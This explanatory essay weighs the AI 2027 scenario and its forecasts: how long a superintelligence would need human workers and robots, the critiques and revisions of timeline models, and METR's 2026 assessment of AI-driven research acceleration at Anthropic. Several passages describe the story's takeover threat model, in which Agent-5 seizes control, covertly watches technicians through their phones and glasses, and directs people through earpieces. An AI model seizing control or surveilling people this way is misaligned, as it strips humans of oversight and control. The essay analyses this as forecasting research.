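The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks all these estimates are far too fast. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation with Ajeya Cotra in the magazine *Asterisk*, he gives less than a 10% chance that AI becomes self-sufficient within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens. Cotra, of the AI evaluation group METR, thinks AI is more likely than not to become self-sufficient within ten years.

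Lee's view comes from years of reporting on robots. He once wrote that Starship's small delivery robots seemed about to appear everywhere. They worked well and needed no breakthrough, but six years later they were still uncommon. Self-driving taxis also work now but will take years to replace most drivers. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype humanoid to 100 million or a billion affordable ones, and he doesn't think a good prototype exists yet. Human hands have far better touch than robot hands. Human bodies also last for decades and heal, while a robot that needs a new elbow motor every week is of little use to a business.

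Cotra thinks robots are limited more by their AI than by their hardware. If she is right, better AI would make existing robots useful very quickly, and superintelligence would remove the main obstacle. Binder similarly argues that a machine with a competent operator can already do skilled work, since people have operated machines by remote control since the 1940s, including to handle radioactive material and perform surgery. These arguments answer the objection about hands better than the one about repairs. A robot that keeps breaking is a problem however clever its operator is, though an AI with plenty of spare robots could tolerate breakdowns for longer than a business could.

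Lee also doubts that AIs would know enough to run chip factories. If everyone in the chip industry disappeared and left only the machines and textbooks, he thinks restarting the factories might take decades, because so much of the knowledge is in particular technicians' heads. Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt also find, in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, that a shortage of skilled people limits how fast the industry can grow over the next decade. Cotra replies that companies will train AIs on this work because it is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could learn the rest by trial and error. In AI 2027, the technicians are still there in 2028 and Agent-5 watches them through their phones and glasses, so it has time to learn from them before they go.

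Chips could still delay the robots for other reasons. In the comments on *AI industrial takeoff*, one reader argued that money might not be enough to expand chipmaking quickly, because the industry is so complicated and its equipment takes so long to make. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, so the economy could build extra chipmaking capacity to make up for the delays, but Binder had not studied the question in detail.

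Lee's hardest objection to answer is that the economy depends on so many different jobs. People have to repair a particular machine at a particular mine in Chile, climb telephone poles and crawl under floors to connect cables. Even if robots did 99% of such work, people would have to be on hand all over the world to do the rest. Lee guesses that an AI civilisation would need tens of millions of them, though he is unsure and also mentions hundreds of millions. The robots of late 2029 could work as many hours as that many people, but could replace them only if they could also do the last 1% of the work. Binder is less worried about a few tasks that robots can't do, because people freed from all the other work could do them. Production would then keep growing, but the AI would still depend on people.

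Lee's evidence comes from companies run by people, many of which have thin profits, so it is limited evidence of what a superintelligence with trillions of dollars could do. His forecast also includes the time needed to develop such an AI, which AI 2027 assumes already exists. But he accepts the arrangement that AI 2027 describes in 2028. He thinks an AI could run a society by giving instructions to people with cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them, if people put up with it. If he is right, Agent-5 could take control as early as AI 2027 describes and still need human workers well into the late 2030s.

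## When would this period begin, and how have the authors' estimates changed?

The earlier superintelligence arrives, the longer it is likely to need human workers. There would be very few robots in 2027, so Agent-5 has to build its industry from almost nothing. If superintelligence arrived in the 2030s, much of that industry might already exist.

The forecasts behind AI 2027's dates stop at superintelligence. Two supplements published with the story estimate when AI will automate coding and how quickly it will improve after that, but neither covers the robot phase. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced both, but it also leaves out hardware production and the automation of the wider economy. The revisions since then change when the period starts but give no new estimate of how long it lasts.

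### Dating the superhuman coder

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimate when a leading AI company will have a superhuman coder. This AI would do the coding tasks in AI research 30 times faster than the company's best engineer. The company could also run 30 copies of it for every human engineer, using 5% of its computing budget.

One of their methods extends a trend found by the evaluation group METR, which measures AIs by how long their hardest tasks would take a skilled person. In March 2025 the best AI could do 15-minute tasks with 80% reliability. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that this "time horizon" was doubling every 4.5 months. They extended the trend to the horizon they thought a superhuman coder would need, then added time for making the AI fast and cheap enough. Lifland put the required horizon at ten years and Jurkovic at six weeks, yet both got a median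 estimate of 2027.

The other method starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems that people have worked on for up to eight hours. The forecasters estimated when AIs would match the best humans on it, then added time for what the benchmark leaves out, such as handling huge codebases, following vague instructions and working on several projects at once. The time Lifland added comes to about three and a half years at the 2024 rate of progress, though help from AI would shorten that. The resulting medians were 2027 for Jurkovic, 2028 for Lifland and 2032 for professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch.

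The forecasters' overall medians for the arrival of a superhuman coder were 2028, 2030 and 2033, after allowing for wars, recessions and mistakes in the methods. AI 2027 places this arrival in March 2027, earlier than all three medians.

### What a critic found wrong

In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of both methods. The main objection was to the shape of the time-horizon curve. Lifland put a 45% chance, and Jurkovic 40%, on growth in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months, so the AI's time horizon becomes infinite by December 2028, however short it was at the start.

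The supplement's forecast depends mostly on the choice of growth curve. By its figures, going from 15-minute tasks to tasks of ten working years takes about 16 doublings, which would need 73 months at a steady pace but only 37 if each doubling is faster than the last. If the best AI of March 2025 could manage only one-second tasks, which are 900 times shorter, the superhuman coder would arrive almost four years later at a steady pace but only about five months later on the accelerating curve.

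Titotal also argued that the curves fitted METR's past data badly, that the simulation ignored the curve the supplement had fitted to RE-Bench scores, and that a graph the authors had shared did not come from their model. Lifland accepted some criticisms and agreed to change the write-up, but disagreed about method. The authors have since confirmed that the graph was wrong. In December 2025 they also disclosed a bug that had exaggerated how much AI would speed up research along the way and had moved the model's median by about nine months.

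Lifland kept the accelerating curve. The AI Futures Project argues that AIs will eventually beat people at tasks of any length, so the trend must reach infinity at some point. That is a good reason to expect acceleration eventually, but it doesn't show that acceleration has begun or that 10% per doubling is the right rate. The authors later moved closer to titotal's view. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say the time-horizon method has "huge weaknesses", partly because disagreement about acceleration can lead to vastly different dates.

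### From coding to superintelligence

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) assume that a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and estimate how long it would take to get from there to superintelligence. For each step, they guess how long human researchers would need with no help from AI and no increase in computing power for training. They then divide that time by the AI R&D progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI software improves with AI help than without it.

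| Milestone | Median forecast | Date in the story | Human-only years to the next milestone | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 (assumed) | March 2027 | 4 | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 | August 2027 | 19 | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | November 2027 | 95 | 250 |
| Superintelligence | April 2028 | December 2027 | – | 2,000 |

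A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) can do the best human researcher's whole job, including deciding which experiments to run. Going from a SAR to an AI vastly better than any human researcher would take people 19 years. If AI made research 25 times faster, the same work would take about nine months, and at 250 times faster it would take four weeks. The speedup rises from 25 to 250 along the way, so the simulated time falls between these two figures, and the median dates for the two levels of AI are about four months apart.

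The three steps add up to 118 years of human research. These numbers are mostly guesses. The 80% interval runs from 2.3 to 380 years for the 19-year step, and from 2.4 to a million years for the 95-year step. The multipliers are also uncertain. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times faster but research only five times faster, because experiments would still take time to run. They relied heavily on AI researchers' answers about hypothetical situations to estimate the multiplier of 25.

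The authors' 80% interval for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100. The story's date of December 2027 is four months before their median, even though the forecast assumes that a superhuman coder arrives early.

Some readers took the title as a firm prediction and accused Kokotajlo and colleagues of backing away from it when they later gave longer estimates. In November 2025 the authors added a note to the scenario explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year, not their median. The median was later because the possible dates extended much further after 2027 than before it.

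In April 2025, Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was working on the story. Other members had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario" and admitted that the team had kept 2027 partly because changing it would have been annoying.

### Estimates lengthen, then shorten

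The December 2025 model uses a different coding milestone, the Automated Coder (AC), which a company has when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one. Most of the change came from better modelling, especially of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding, and less came from news about AI.

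In the new model, the intelligence explosion can also fizzle out. An AI project could run short of computing power for experiments, or good ideas could become harder to find faster than AIs got better at finding them. Lifland gave a 30% chance of getting from an Automated Coder to superintelligence within a year and 60% within three. The model's figure for three years was 43%, which he raised partly because the automation of chipmaking and the wider economy, which the model leaves out, might make up for slower progress in software.

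In February 2026 the authors checked the story's predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). They found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the story's pace, which they later revised to 75%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, but scores on a well-known coding benchmark were behind, and so was the speedup that AI gave to AI research, which matters most for the dates. At 65% of the story's pace, the takeoff that AI 2027 fits into 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. When they allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, they moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

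The authors then shortened their estimates. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) attributes the change to faster growth in METR's time horizons and to the success of coding agents. Kokotajlo was also impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and cut his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one year.

| Median for an Automated Coder | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
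|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The August update added a method based on coding uplift, or how many times faster programmers work with AI, instead of time horizons. Kokotajlo estimated the current uplift at 2 and took 20 as the level for an Automated Coder. He guessed that the gain over working without AI (the uplift minus 1) doubles every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

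The starting figure for uplift is uncertain. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift at about 4. The authors were somewhat reassured that time horizons, uplift and company revenue all gave similar dates. They also judged that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

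### METR's visit to Anthropic

The largest revision came less than three months later. Between August and October 2026, a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They looked at internal data on its models and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

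Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The speedup is also hard to measure. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Many of the benchmark tasks have clear right answers, which real work often lacks.

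On 10 November Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that METR's estimates imply AI is making progress 1.7 times faster. That would put reality five months ahead of AI 2027 on the measure that had been behind in February. The result surprised them because their August forecasts had given such a large speedup by November less than a 4% chance, even with Kokotajlo's settings.

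All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave only a 50% chance of one arriving before 2029. The forecasters also put a 35–65% chance on top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) arriving before 2028. TED-AI would match the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task and could automate all white-collar work.

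They reached these dates in several ways. Extrapolating the recent improvement in research taste (skill at choosing experiments and learning from them) gives a superhuman AI researcher in July or September 2027. Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated imply late 2027, and its staff's estimates of their own speedup imply mid-2028. When the forecasters kept only the model runs that matched a 1.7-fold speedup, the median was February 2027. Runs that also had to match a much smaller speedup in May gave later dates.

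Most of these methods rely on data from Anthropic, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. The forecasters also say they published quickly, may have made mistakes, and have not worked out why their earlier model was so wrong.

TED-AI is less capable than the superintelligence of AI 2027, which must be much better than the best humans. In February, Kokotajlo's median time from full automation of coding to superintelligence was about a year and Lifland's was about two. Very fast takeoffs are less likely in the August model because it includes the time needed to train new AIs. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in the second half of 2027, superintelligence would arrive in 2028 or 2029 by those estimates, somewhat later than in the story.

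### Doubts about 2027

Whether AI explains the acceleration depends on how much faster it makes researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that they would have to work far more than twice as fast to double the overall pace of progress. Some progress comes from using more computing power for training, so algorithms would have to improve two to three times faster. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers would have to work four to nine times faster. Good ideas also get used up sooner when progress is fast, so Cotra thinks the speedup may need to be about ten times by now. Anthropic's staff reported 12 times in informal polls. If the acceleration keeps compounding, a simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

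Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, finds such a large speedup unbelievable, because if AI made researchers even seven times faster, Anthropic should prefer firing 98% of them to giving up its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, they typically said they would give up 40% of their colleagues. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speedup of about 1.3 times, which would make overall progress only 10–12% faster. But OpenAI's question compared its newest AI with the older GPT-5.2, so the answer leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 had already contributed.

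Tadepalli's better argument is that METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training as the explanation, but not for experiments. A company whose researchers had become more productive would want to give them more computing power to test their ideas. If Anthropic doubled its usual growth in computing power for experiments, progress would be about 1.24 times faster without any further help from AI. Tadepalli also notes that Google DeepMind's public models have caught up, which is surprising if OpenAI and Anthropic had been pulling ahead with stronger AIs of their own.

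Other responses fall between these two. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) finds strong evidence that AI research will be automated earlier, but only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion will follow. AI has added more research labour than he expected, but a shortage of computing power for experiments could still limit what that labour achieves. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Unless there is a slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He calls it realistic but unlikely that people will lose control of the future in 2027, as they do in the story.

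Tadepalli also questions the step from a superhuman AI researcher to an AI that beats experts in every field. METR's evidence covers only AI research, and an AI might need data from other kinds of work, which it could not get quickly. If that step took several years, companies could use their AIs to build robots in the meantime, since Binder's one-year doubling time requires only AI that can do human work. A superintelligence that arrived after these robots were built would need people for less time than Agent-5 does.
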